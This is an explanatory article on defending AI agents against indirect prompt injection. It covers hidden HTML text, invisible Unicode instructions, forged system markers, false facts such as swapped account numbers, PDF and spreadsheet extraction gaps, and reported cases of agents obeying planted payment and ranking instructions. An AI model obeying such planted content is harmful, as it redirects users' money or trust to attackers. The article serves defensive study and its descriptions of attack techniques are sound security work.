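# Sanitising tool results and checking release status before content reaches an AI agent

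## How outside content reaches a model, and where a firewall can stand

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a database, and reads the data they return until it has finished a user's task. The data from each call is the tool result. Strangers wrote much of this data, and some of them may have written it to redirect the agent. Other parts may be drafts or restricted records that the user has no right to see yet. A content firewall inspects each tool result and controls how much of it the model reads.

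Research on agent security is young and focuses much more on attacks than on defences. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper.

### One request through the agent loop

Take a user who asks a banking agent to pay the bill in a file. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, use almost exactly this request as a test case. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and they carry over to a bank with little change:

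1. The runtime, meaning the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The prompt becomes a sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. From these the model produces new tokens, which form either a final answer or a tool call. Here they form a call to read the file.
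3. The runtime executes the call and gets back the text of the bill.
4. The runtime appends that text to the prompt and queries the model again. The context, which is all the text a model has before it when it produces its next output, now holds the instructions, the request, the call and every word of the file.
5. The model produces its next action, a payment with the amount and account number it found in the bill. The runtime executes the payment and appends the confirmation, and the model writes a closing message to the user.

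An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times for one request. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, and the history carries over when the user sends another message. A hostile sentence in the bill therefore stays in the context at least until the runtime condenses the conversation. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such a sentence to tell the agent to wait for a later task that provides the tools the attack needs.

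The obvious place for a firewall is therefore between steps 3 and 4. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a probe at that point scans file contents, web pages, shell output and external tool responses before they enter the context.

The bill also shows why a firewall's job is hard, because the user named the action but left the details to the file, so the file is supposed to influence what the agent does. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such a task "param-open". In a fully specified task, the user gives every detail, and in an "action-open" task, the user tells the agent to do whatever the content asks. Attacks succeeded far more often on the action-open tasks. A firewall that removed everything that influences the agent's next step would also remove the account number the agent needs to pay the bill.

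### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Suppose someone has slipped a sentence into the bill asking for a second transfer, to a different account. A person would wonder who wrote it, but the model receives the user's request and the stranger's sentence as the same kind of input, in one sequence of tokens.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms that expected a name or an address. Parameterised queries solved the problem by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never executes the input. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they only predict the next token from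 the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He recommends that designers put more effort into limiting what the system can do than into keeping hostile content away from the model. This is a serious objection to relying on a firewall alone, but a firewall can still be useful if it makes attacks less likely to succeed.

Each piece of text in a prompt sits between tags that mark its role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. A model should treat text under the tool tag as information and never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags determine which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier on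 the model's internal states, to name the tag. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a harmless conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as "own reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, so the scores depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe found the least role confusion and 70% where it found the most.

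In one test in the same paper, however, a plain injected command in a web page worked at most 2% of the time on five of the six models and 26% of the time on the sixth. Ye and colleagues say current models resist familiar attacks because they have memorised known patterns, which would explain why human testers who vary their wording still succeed.

Researchers have tried to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Prompting and fine-tuning did not produce a reliable one without making the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model's architecture. It rotates the embeddings of data (the vectors that represent each token inside the model) so that the same word is represented differently in an instruction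 and in a document. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. A firewall doesn't require access to the model's internals, which is much of its appeal to anyone who rents a model from a provider.

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect, and content firewalls exist mainly for the indirect form. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker with no direct access to the system plants text in content that the agent will later retrieve. The user is usually unaware of this. The attacker can publish the text on a web page and wait, or email it to the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that tells the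 recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

### What goes into a firewall and what comes out

A firewall always has the tool result, and it may have the user's task, which helps it judge whether a passage belongs. For example, a bank account number is normal in a bill but odd in a hotel review. It may also have the record's metadata, such as its owner, publication date, approval state and access list, which the document's wording seldom reveals.

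Its output takes one of five forms:

| Output | What the model reads when the bill contains a hostile sentence |
|---|---|
| Pass | The whole file, hostile sentence included |
| Block | Nothing, or a notice that the firewall withheld the file; some designs stop the agent altogether |
| Remove part | The bill without the sentence |
| Replace | A new text in place of the file, for instance just payee, account and amount |
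| Hold for review | Nothing until a person has looked at the file |

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a firewall that receives the tool result, the user's task and the arguments of the tool call, and returns a cleaned result. A second component strips private details from outgoing tool calls before they reach the tool.

Other defences act elsewhere in the loop. Ma and colleagues sort defences into three types. Filters, which include content firewalls, screen what the agent reads. Prompt-level methods keep the data's content but mark it or surround it with reminders. System-level methods restrict what the agent may do, whatever it has read.

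### Safe to read, and released to this reader

A tool result should reach the model only if its text is safe to read and the record is released to this reader. Safety depends on whether anybody has planted instructions in the text, while release depends on the record's status and who is asking. A result can meet either condition without meeting the other.

A published page can be hostile. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page, invisible to human visitors, could steer Bing Chat when it read the page from the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. The page was public, so a check of its release status would have let it through.

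A draft can be free of malicious content and still need to be kept secret. Suppose a company keeps all its press releases in one database, including finished quarterly results that are under embargo until Thursday. On Tuesday, a shareholder asks the company's support agent how the quarter went. The agent searches the database, finds the draft, and tells the shareholder the results two days before the market is due to learn them. Even a perfect injection detector would rightly pass the draft, because nobody has tampered with it.

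The two kinds of check also fail in different ways. Deciding whether a sentence is an attack requires a judgement about language, and any component that makes this judgement will sometimes be wrong. Release status is a stored value that a few lines of code can compare with a rule, so the result is as reliable as the records. If an editor forgets to mark a draft as a draft, the code will let it through even though the comparison works correctly.

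### Who counts as trusted

A threat model states what an attacker can do and which parts of the system the defender trusts. Ma and colleagues give the usual one for this field. It assumes that the user is honest and that nobody has tampered with the model, the runtime or the installed defences. The content that tools return is untrusted, since an adversary may have written any of it. The attacker can write to at least one place that the agent will read, such as a review or an email, and can observe whether an attack worked, but cannot access the model's weights or see inside the defence. The attacker wants the agent to call a tool that the user never asked for, or to call a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose. In the banking case, that could be an extra transfer, or the requested payment sent to the wrong account.

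Bhagwatkar and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions. They also assume that the defender does not know in advance which tools return poisoned data, so the firewall has to treat every result as potentially poisoned.

Trust in the tools themselves is the weakest part of this arrangement. Tool descriptions also go into the prompt, and in many systems they come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to discover and call tools. Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. A firewall that inspects only tool results does not check the tool descriptions.

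Release status needs a slightly different threat model, because information can be disclosed improperly without an attack. The shareholder in the example asked an honest question. Trusting the user here means that the agent should follow their instructions, but it doesn't entitle them to read every record the agent can open.

### Four measures, with a small count

Suppose a test has 20 user tasks and five attacker goals. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. If it completes 16 of the 20, its benign utility is 80%.

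Pairing every task with every goal gives 100 attacked runs. In 12 of them the agent carries out the injected instruction, so the attack success rate is 12%. In 65 it completes the user's task, so utility under attack is 65%. The two groups can overlap. Suppose that in five runs the agent both pays the bill and makes the attacker's transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude such runs from utility under attack, which would lower it to 60%, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues count every run that completes the user's task. For GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with no defence, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report a benign utility of 83%, a utility under attack of 50% and an attack success rate of 58%. The last two add up to 108%, so some runs must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

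The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags. If a detector flags 6 of 200 clean tool results, the rate is 3%. If errors are independent, an agent that reads ten clean results during a task has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm. If each alarm stops the agent, roughly a quarter of such tasks would fail without any attack.

No single figure is enough to judge a firewall. One that blocks every tool result has an attack success rate of zero, but the agent it protects can't complete tasks that need those results, such as paying a bill.

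### AgentDojo

Many of the published figures on content firewalls come from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing them within each setting gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949 in the version they used. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) stresses that it appears inside realistic content instead of at the end of a tool's response. After each run, ordinary code checks whether the money moved or the email went out in the simulated world. A language model used as the judge might be fooled by the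 same text that fooled the agent.

AgentDojo is still widely used, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found several flaws in the benchmark. In some cases the attack text overwrites data the task depends on, such as the items and amounts in a bill, so no agent could complete the task even if it resisted the attack. One Slack task is marked as failed unless the recipient's inbox has grown by exactly one message, even when the right message is there. After such faults were repaired, an undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 61% to 72% against one of the benchmark's standard attacks, so some of the damage in older results came from the benchmark itself.

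The scores have two further limits. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, but Ma and colleagues complain that most evaluations replay the fixed texts that came with it. Those texts reveal little about an attacker who rewrites a text after each failure. Also, every security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. The benchmark has no embargoed drafts and no readers without clearance, so its scores concern only whether content is safe to read.

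## What attackers put into the content that agents read

In the usual threat model, an attacker can write to at least one place that the agent will read. For someone building a firewall, it is useful to sort what attackers write there by the evidence it leaves. An open command tells the model to do something other than the user's task. Other commands pose as a system message or a policy update. A false fact, such as a changed account number on a bill, steers the agent without a command. Attackers can also hide commands or false facts in text that a model reads but a person looking at the page does not see.

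Most of what researchers know about real cases comes from the public web, because outsiders can search it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injection. They checked the matches partly by hand, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and ended with 15,387 confirmed injection texts on 11,722 pages.

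### Open commands

The sentence on the banking agent's bill asking for a second transfer is an explicit command. Khodayari and colleagues found a direct order to abandon the current task in 99% of their confirmed texts. That figure is partly a result of how they searched. Many of their search phrases were variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions, so the search was unlikely to find texts without such an order.

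The wording is repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the texts into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of the cases, so a short list of patterns would catch most of this collection. Another 144 templates occur only once.

Most attackers tried to disrupt the AI system reading the page. They did this in 8,894 texts, nearly always by asking for random numbers, repeated nonsense or endless text, though 157 of these texts contain database or shell commands. In another 1,521 texts, they promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. They asked for secrets or the system prompt in only 13.

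Many of the people who wrote these texts don't seem to be attackers. In 4,093 texts, they were trying to keep personal data or copyrighted work away from scrapers, and 3,096 texts are traps for bots, such as a line in a sign-up form that asks any AI filling it in to include a certain word. (One text can have several purposes, so the counts overlap.) These texts still fit the definition of indirect prompt injection, because an agent that obeys them serves the page's author instead of its user. It is less clear whether a firewall should remove them, because an agent that never sees the trap in a job application form will pass a test meant to keep agents out.

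The wording that identifies an open command also appears in writing about such commands. About half of the 31,206 matches that Khodayari and colleagues started with were something else, such as tutorials, code examples and news articles. In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google's researchers also found that most hits from a simple search were harmless. Even an actual instruction to a model, placed in a web page by a stranger, can be harmless. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a note telling AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses.

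Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026), describes ten texts that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. Sewani suggests using context to distinguish attacks from examples of attacks, by checking whether the phrase is hidden and whether it gives an AI an order, but concedes that this analysis does not scale easily.

### Commands that pose as system messages

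The operator's instructions are meant to outrank text from a tool, so an attacker gains by sounding like the operator. Several of Forcepoint's ten cases work this way. One author left a comment in the page's code, between markers imitating a system override, telling the agent to open the site's administration page for an urgent security assessment. Another claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden any answer about the page, and told the model to write a poem about corn instead. On a different site, the author combined imitation system tags with a string of the kind Anthropic publishes so developers can trigger a refusal in tests, apparently to make the model stop answering.

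Unit 42 found a more elaborate case in December 2025, on a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The seller had included text telling AI ad reviewers that new system instructions had replaced the old ones, that a compliance team had already validated the ad, and that they must approve it. The page contained 24 injection attempts, delivered in different ways, presumably so that one would get through if a filter caught the rest. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text got past a working ad reviewer.

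Ye and colleagues found that models infer a text's role largely from its style, which suggests why these disguises might work. The disguises also give a firewall specific signs to look for. The operator's real instructions never arrive in a tool result, so a system marker there is suspicious regardless of what follows it. Forged field boundaries, which attackers use to make the data appear to end early, are suspicious too. The exception, again, is writing about the subject, since developer documentation may show such markers as examples.

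Claims of authority in ordinary prose are harder to catch. An agent that handles a company's mail reads many genuine policy updates, and an attacker can forge one without using any odd markers.

It is hard to say how common this disguise is. Unit 42 classifies 85.2% of the persuasion methods in its data as "social engineering", a label that covers false authority and fake compliance tasks. But it also applies the label to a line that just orders the model to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The share of texts that impersonate an operator or a policy must be lower, and Unit 42 does not report that share separately.

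### False facts

An attacker can change only the account number on a bill. An agent asked to pay the bill then follows the user's request but sends the money to the wrong account. A detector that looks for commands finds nothing, because no sentence in the file addresses a model. Any evidence of the change is outside the file, for instance in the account number the supplier used last month.

False claims about who runs a site work similarly. Unit 42 describes a page that impersonates a popular betting company. Its visible footer presents the page as the company's official site in India and the only source to trust. A genuine official site might well use similar wording.

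The best-documented cases are two campaigns described in the security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026). In one, a payment scam, the attacker built documentation pages for a fake Python library and filled them with keywords so that a coding agent searching for help would find them. The attacker used the pages' structured data, a machine-readable summary that sites provide for search engines, to present a $3 developer licence as the remedy for a missing-licence error, with a payment link. Text positioned off the screen repeated this claim as instructions to the agent. People who opened the page saw the payment options too, so the site was also an ordinary scam aimed at developers.

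Zscaler tested the page on its own agent, which had tools for browsing and paying, in a sandbox where no real money could move. The agent made the payment when running on four of the 26 models tested: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler set no spending limit so that it could measure the greatest possible exposure. A limit might not have helped much, since most would allow a $3 payment, but requiring the user to confirm every payment would have. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so the test doesn't show how often these four would pay in this set-up.

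The attacker had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. SC Media's account of the campaign mentions sites that asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. One of the linked sites, which poses as a runners' blog, had already appeared in Unit 42's March report, with an off-screen instruction to buy running shoes.

In the other campaign, the attacker copied DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address. The structured data named the real company as publisher, and hidden text told models to rank the fake page first for searches about DeBank, including the question of whether it is safe. Zscaler asked the 26 models which sites to trust, under three conditions:

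| What the agent had to go on | Models that judged the fake site legitimate |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official DeBank site | None |
| The fake site and other web pages, without the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

One failure in 26 is too few to rank the models, but the pattern makes sense. A model that can see the real site can compare the fake with it; otherwise, it has to judge the fake on its own claims. This suggests that a firewall should check important facts against a record the attacker cannot edit. Both pages also contained hidden commands, so the tests do not isolate the effect of false facts. Zscaler did not test the same models on a page of plausible lies with no commands.

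### Text hidden from people

Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of their texts as not visible to people. Roughly 70% of the total were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code, metadata, structured data, and the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. Most of the remaining hidden texts were in the page itself, but their authors had used styling to match the text colour to the background, cover the text with another element, or shrink it to a pixel. In one of Forcepoint's cases, the author used a style that web developers normally reserve for screen readers.

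Unit 42's figures are quite different, with visible plain text the most common delivery method at 37.8%. The gap may come partly from the samples, since Unit 42 counted what its own security products had detected, and partly from how hidden text was defined. Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in a browser and counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, an accessibility standard for comfortable reading, or if it was outside the visible part of the window. Their hidden cases may therefore include some faint but legible text and some text that a reader would reach by scrolling. A line in a footer, like the betting site's, could be counted as either hidden or visible. In both sets of figures, a good deal of the injected text that a firewall has to handle is not hidden.

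Hidden text is still useful evidence of an attack, especially when it contains a command. Ordinary pages contain plenty of hidden text, such as closed menus and labels for blind readers, but very little of it contains instructions for an AI.

Many tools strip a page down to plain text before passing it on, which accidentally removes that evidence and makes a white-on-white sentence look like any other. Khodayari and colleagues measured the effect by having 13 models summarise pages with 100 different injected texts, each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. Models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on the page's full code, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% on the raw server response. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs.

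The rates for the code and the raw response are low partly because the inputs were so long that models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% and 25.8% of runs, respectively. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because only 3.5% of its runs failed, and its rate was still less than a third of plain text's. So a firewall that looks for concealment should inspect the page before anything flattens it. The test covered only summaries, and an agent with tools might behave better or worse. In six runs the model pointed out the injected instruction and then obeyed it, which is a reason not to treat a model's warning as protection.

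Some attackers hide text from scanners as well as from people. On the military-glasses page, Unit 42 found encoded commands, commands split across several page elements, and invisible characters inserted between letters to defeat keyword filters. A script assembled another command in the browser after a delay, so a scanner that read only the original code would have missed it.

The same methods also work in emails, which can use the same formatting code as web pages. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (August 2026) reports a Forcepoint laboratory test in which hidden text in an email took over a summariser. The summariser had no defences, so the test confirms that the attack can work through email but doesn't measure how well any firewall would stop it.

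### How much of this there is

Confirmed injection is rare on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found it on 9,676 of the Common Crawl pages they searched, or about eight in a million. It often lasts, though. Of the affected pages for which they found an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained injected text at that time.

Google's researchers searched the same archive, which adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. They looked for known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each one belonged on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. Besides pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI readers away, they found some texts they classed as malicious, which aimed to steal data or delete files. This category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to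 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The texts were mostly crude, and Google attributes them largely to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

Forcepoint sees the attacks as more organised. Sewani thinks the templates shared across several sites suggest common tooling, and treats a hidden request for a $5,000 PayPal payment as an attack ready for use. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse than Forcepoint did, but say their data does not show coordination. People who copy a well-known phrase from a blog post would leave the same traces. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (April 2026), which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The payment scam that Zscaler reported, which involved ten repositories, comes closer to one.

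None of these reports documents a theft from a real user's agent. Zscaler found payments to the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet, but they were larger than the site asked for, so the money may have come from earlier attacks. Forcepoint, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the threat they describe, which gives them a reason to present it as serious.

The larger problem is that a scan finds only the patterns it looks for. Forcepoint's ten cases came from searches for phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions or that begin by addressing a language model. False facts without commands, such as a changed account number, contain no such phrase, so they hardly appear in any of the counts, however common they are. Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound and say they would miss, among other things, disguised text, text in other languages and instructions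 in images. A site can also show its injected text only to AI agents and serve a clean page to the archive's crawler.

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media, and nobody outside a company can scan its mailboxes, shared files or support tickets. Agents with access to money and private records do much of their reading in these places. Most attack texts on the web are also fixed strings, written for any agent that reads them and not adapted to a particular agent's defences.

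The table lists the checks aimed at each class of attack. It leaves out poisoned tool descriptions, where the check is approval of the tool itself.

| Attack class | Usual aim | Evidence available to a firewall | Check aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open command | Spoil the output, promote something or trigger an action | An order to a model, often in stock phrases and unrelated to the text around it | Detectors; models that rewrite the result without the order; passing on only the fields the task needs |
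| Command posing as a system message or policy | Borrow the operator's authority to get an approval, a refusal or a privileged action | System markers or claims of authority in outside content | Format cleaning for the markers; detectors for the wording |
| False fact | Redirect a payment or make a fake site look official | Often nothing in the text; a conflict with a trusted record | Comparison with a record the attacker cannot edit, such as a saved payee or a known official address |
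| Text hidden from people | Deliver a command or a false fact without alerting a human reader | A difference between what the browser displays and what the page's code contains | Format cleaning, before the page becomes plain text |

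## Cleaning the format: hidden text, invisible characters and forged boundaries

Format cleaning applies fixed rules to a tool result, without judging whether any sentence is an attack. The rules cover how the text is encoded, how it is displayed and which marks divide it into parts. They take little computing time. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes an open-source CV cleaner that scanned and cleaned each short test document in under half a millisecond.

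A full cleaner decodes and normalises the text, drops invisible characters, parses or renders the page, removes what a person could not see, neutralises marks that imitate message boundaries, and cuts the result to a maximum length. Some steps have to run again because one step can reveal content that another should have removed. For example, a page can contain an invisible character written as an HTML entity, a short code that becomes the character only when software parses the page. A cleaner that dropped invisible characters only before parsing would miss it. ResumeShield therefore parses the page first and cleans the characters afterwards. It then strips forged boundary marks, because an invisible character inside a mark would stop a simple rule from recognising it.

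### Decoding and normalising

A filter that searches for a phrase can miss it if the attacker has encoded it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on agents that make payments, reports that its scanner recognised HTML entities, wide variants of Latin letters, and Greek or Cyrillic letters that look Latin without a separate decoding step. The scanner missed commands in Base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and commands in the percent-sign code that web addresses use. A filter has to decode these to catch them. The tests did not include text encoded more than once, which may take several passes to decode. The filter also can't treat all encoded text as hostile, because emails routinely carry images and attachments in Base64.

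Normalising means replacing variants of a character with one plain form. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines a procedure for this called NFKC. It turns wide letters into ordinary ones, which helps a filter, but it also turns 10² into 102 and 2½% into 21⁄2%. A firewall can avoid damaging figures by searching a normalised copy and passing the original to the model, but the model then still receives any disguised text that the search missed.

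NFKC does not change a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters. A cleaner needs a table of look-alikes to do that. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared two such tables while studying detectors of AI-written text. Their own table of 47 pairs removed 61.8% of the characters an attacker had substituted, while Unicode's much longer list removed 98.0%. But on one of their two English collections, the long list also altered 15% of clean documents, compared with 3% for the short one, partly because it changed some capital I's to lowercase L's. On a Russian page, even the short table would corrupt most of the words. Barach's scanner instead looks for Latin letters mixed with another alphabet within a single word, which ordinary Russian words don't contain.

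### Invisible characters

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. 130 of them left no visible trace, although some may show up in other programs. Attackers put such characters between the letters of a keyword to break it up, as on the military-glasses page that Unit 42 found.

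Attackers can write a whole message in invisible characters. Unicode contains a block of "tag" characters that duplicate the ordinary keyboard characters, but almost no font displays them. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), several leading models read these characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested how often five OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025 followed invisible instructions. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer, written either in tag characters or in a binary code made from two zero-width characters. With no tools and no hint that hidden text was present, the models followed the instruction in at most 1.1% of runs. With a tool for running Python code, the rate was between 0% and 11%. When the system prompt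 also explained the encoding, the most susceptible models complied in 98–100% of runs, often by writing a short program to decode the message.

The low figures better reflect the usual threat model, in which an attacker controls a web page or email but not the system prompt. However, Graves points out that an attacker who writes a tool's description could put the explanation there.

Deleting invisible characters works well. After Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters throughout their documents, cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly. The other 3% differed only because NFKC normalisation had changed characters in the original.

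The damage is mostly to text in other languages. Indic scripts use a zero-width joiner to control how letters combine, and emoji use it to combine several pictures into one. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, removes the joiner wherever it appears, along with characters that control text direction in Hebrew and Arabic. Graves recommends removing the tag characters and the specific patterns that encode messages, while leaving ordinary joiners alone. For example, a 12-character message in the binary code needs a run of 96 zero-width characters, which would serve no spelling purpose between two English words.

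### Text that a browser would hide

Parsing turns a page's code into a tree of elements. Rendering then applies the page's styling to determine what appears on the screen and where. A parser can drop comments and metadata, but it may take a renderer to find that a separate style sheet has made a sentence white on white or put it behind an image.

Checking for only one hiding method misses text hidden in other ways. Khodayari and colleagues found injected text in elements no more than a pixel wide or high on 851 pages, compared with 281 pages that used the standard settings for hiding an element. On another 108 pages, the text was clipped out of view.

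In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested HTML cleaning and Unicode cleaning separately. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts and put injected text in five places. A search component picked out relevant passages, and open-weight models answered questions from them. The table shows how often the models followed the injected text.

| Where the injected text was | No cleaning | HTML cleaning only | Unicode cleaning only |
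|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |

Each kind of cleaning helped against its own targets and did almost nothing elsewhere. Neither had much effect on labels for screen readers. When Guo and Wei combined both with a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage, the average fell from 24.9% to 4.7%, so cleaning alone doesn't account for the drop. Of the attacks that still worked, 49% used commands in the visible body of the page, which format cleaning isn't designed to remove.

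The two cleaning steps together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. The loss could be larger on other sites, because pages often keep answers to common questions in closed panels, or delivery terms behind a tab, and a cleaner that keeps only visible text will delete them. Image descriptions are also hidden from most readers, but they may be a text-only model's only information about a chart.

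Barach argues that an attacker who puts a command in a CV risks detection either way, because hidden text is suspicious whatever it contains and a recruiter might notice visible text. In a test with 72 injected CVs, the scanner missed only four, all of which had a reworded command in plain view. The argument depends on somebody looking at the document, but often nobody looks at the pages an agent reads on its own, so the attacker loses little by leaving the command visible.

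Barach also reports that all the filtering combined still let 16.7% of attacks through, while enclosing the CV between marks that label it as data stopped every attack. The second result follows from the design of the test, because Barach used a simulated model programmed to obey commands outside the marks and never inside them. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect the marks only partly.

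### When the filter and the model read different versions

Cleaning fails most seriously when the firewall checks one version of an item and the model reads another.

In a small personal test described in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden and one in a visible note. The text extractor kept ordinary text from the page's code and ignored its styling, so it dropped the instructions in a comment and an image description but passed the other four to the model. A person reading the page saw a subscription price of £52, but the model also received, a few lines later, an instruction to tell the user that the service was free. A firewall that checked only the page as displayed would have missed three of the four instructions that reached the model.

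Saxton queried the page in three ways, including through an agent that could send email and run commands. Each time, the agent gave the right price, reported the four instructions as untrusted and followed none of them. These results are encouraging, but they come from one page tested on one person's home system.

PDFs have the same problem for a different reason. A PDF stores instructions for drawing characters separately from information about which letters they represent. That information lets people search and copy text, and lets screen readers read it aloud, but the standard doesn't require the two to match. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, describe a font that draws an R on the page while the extractor reads an A. They also show how a word's replacement text, an accessibility feature, can have a completely different meaning from the word itself. In a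 two-column layout, an extractor may read the text in a different order from a person.

Liu and Ming found 25 such gaps and tested them on 16 PDF-processing systems and seven commercial AI services. Each gap affected at least one of the processing systems, and each service was exposed to between 12 and 21 of them. Filters that remove hidden text can't close all of these gaps, because in some cases all the text is visible but its meaning changes when it is extracted. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that the extracted version may matter more for security than the page a person sees, because it determines what enters the prompt.

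*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes another small test, which used an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge, but the PDF's text layer also held an invisible sixth question. When Howard asked Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex for a full answer sheet, both solved the sixth question and remarked that it was not on the printed page. Neither complied with a hidden request to identify its model, and Codex stated that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. With a clean version of the quiz, neither added a question. Howard ran each model only once on each version, so the test gives no failure rate. But it shows that hidden text can add to an agent's work without looking like a command, since a quadratic equation in a maths quiz contains nothing for a detector to flag.

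An office document can display one number and store another. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, gives the example of a spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000 because it is formatted to show thousands in Excel. Many extractors return the stored value, so a manager could approve a budget of $1,000 and an agent could then act on a budget of $1,000,000, even though the file contains no hidden text or commands.

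Across ten common extractors, Li found 19 places in office files where at least one extractor read text that a person would not see, and 12 where at least one extractor dropped text that a person would see. Li then tried the number-format trick on four chat assistants and four coding agents. It succeeded in at least 90% of trials with every assistant and with three of the four coding agents.

One remedy is to render each document as an image for a vision model to read, so that the model gets the same page as the person. Li estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extracting the text. Liu and Ming found one web service where the extracted text was absent for short PDFs but present for longer ones, perhaps because the service switched methods.

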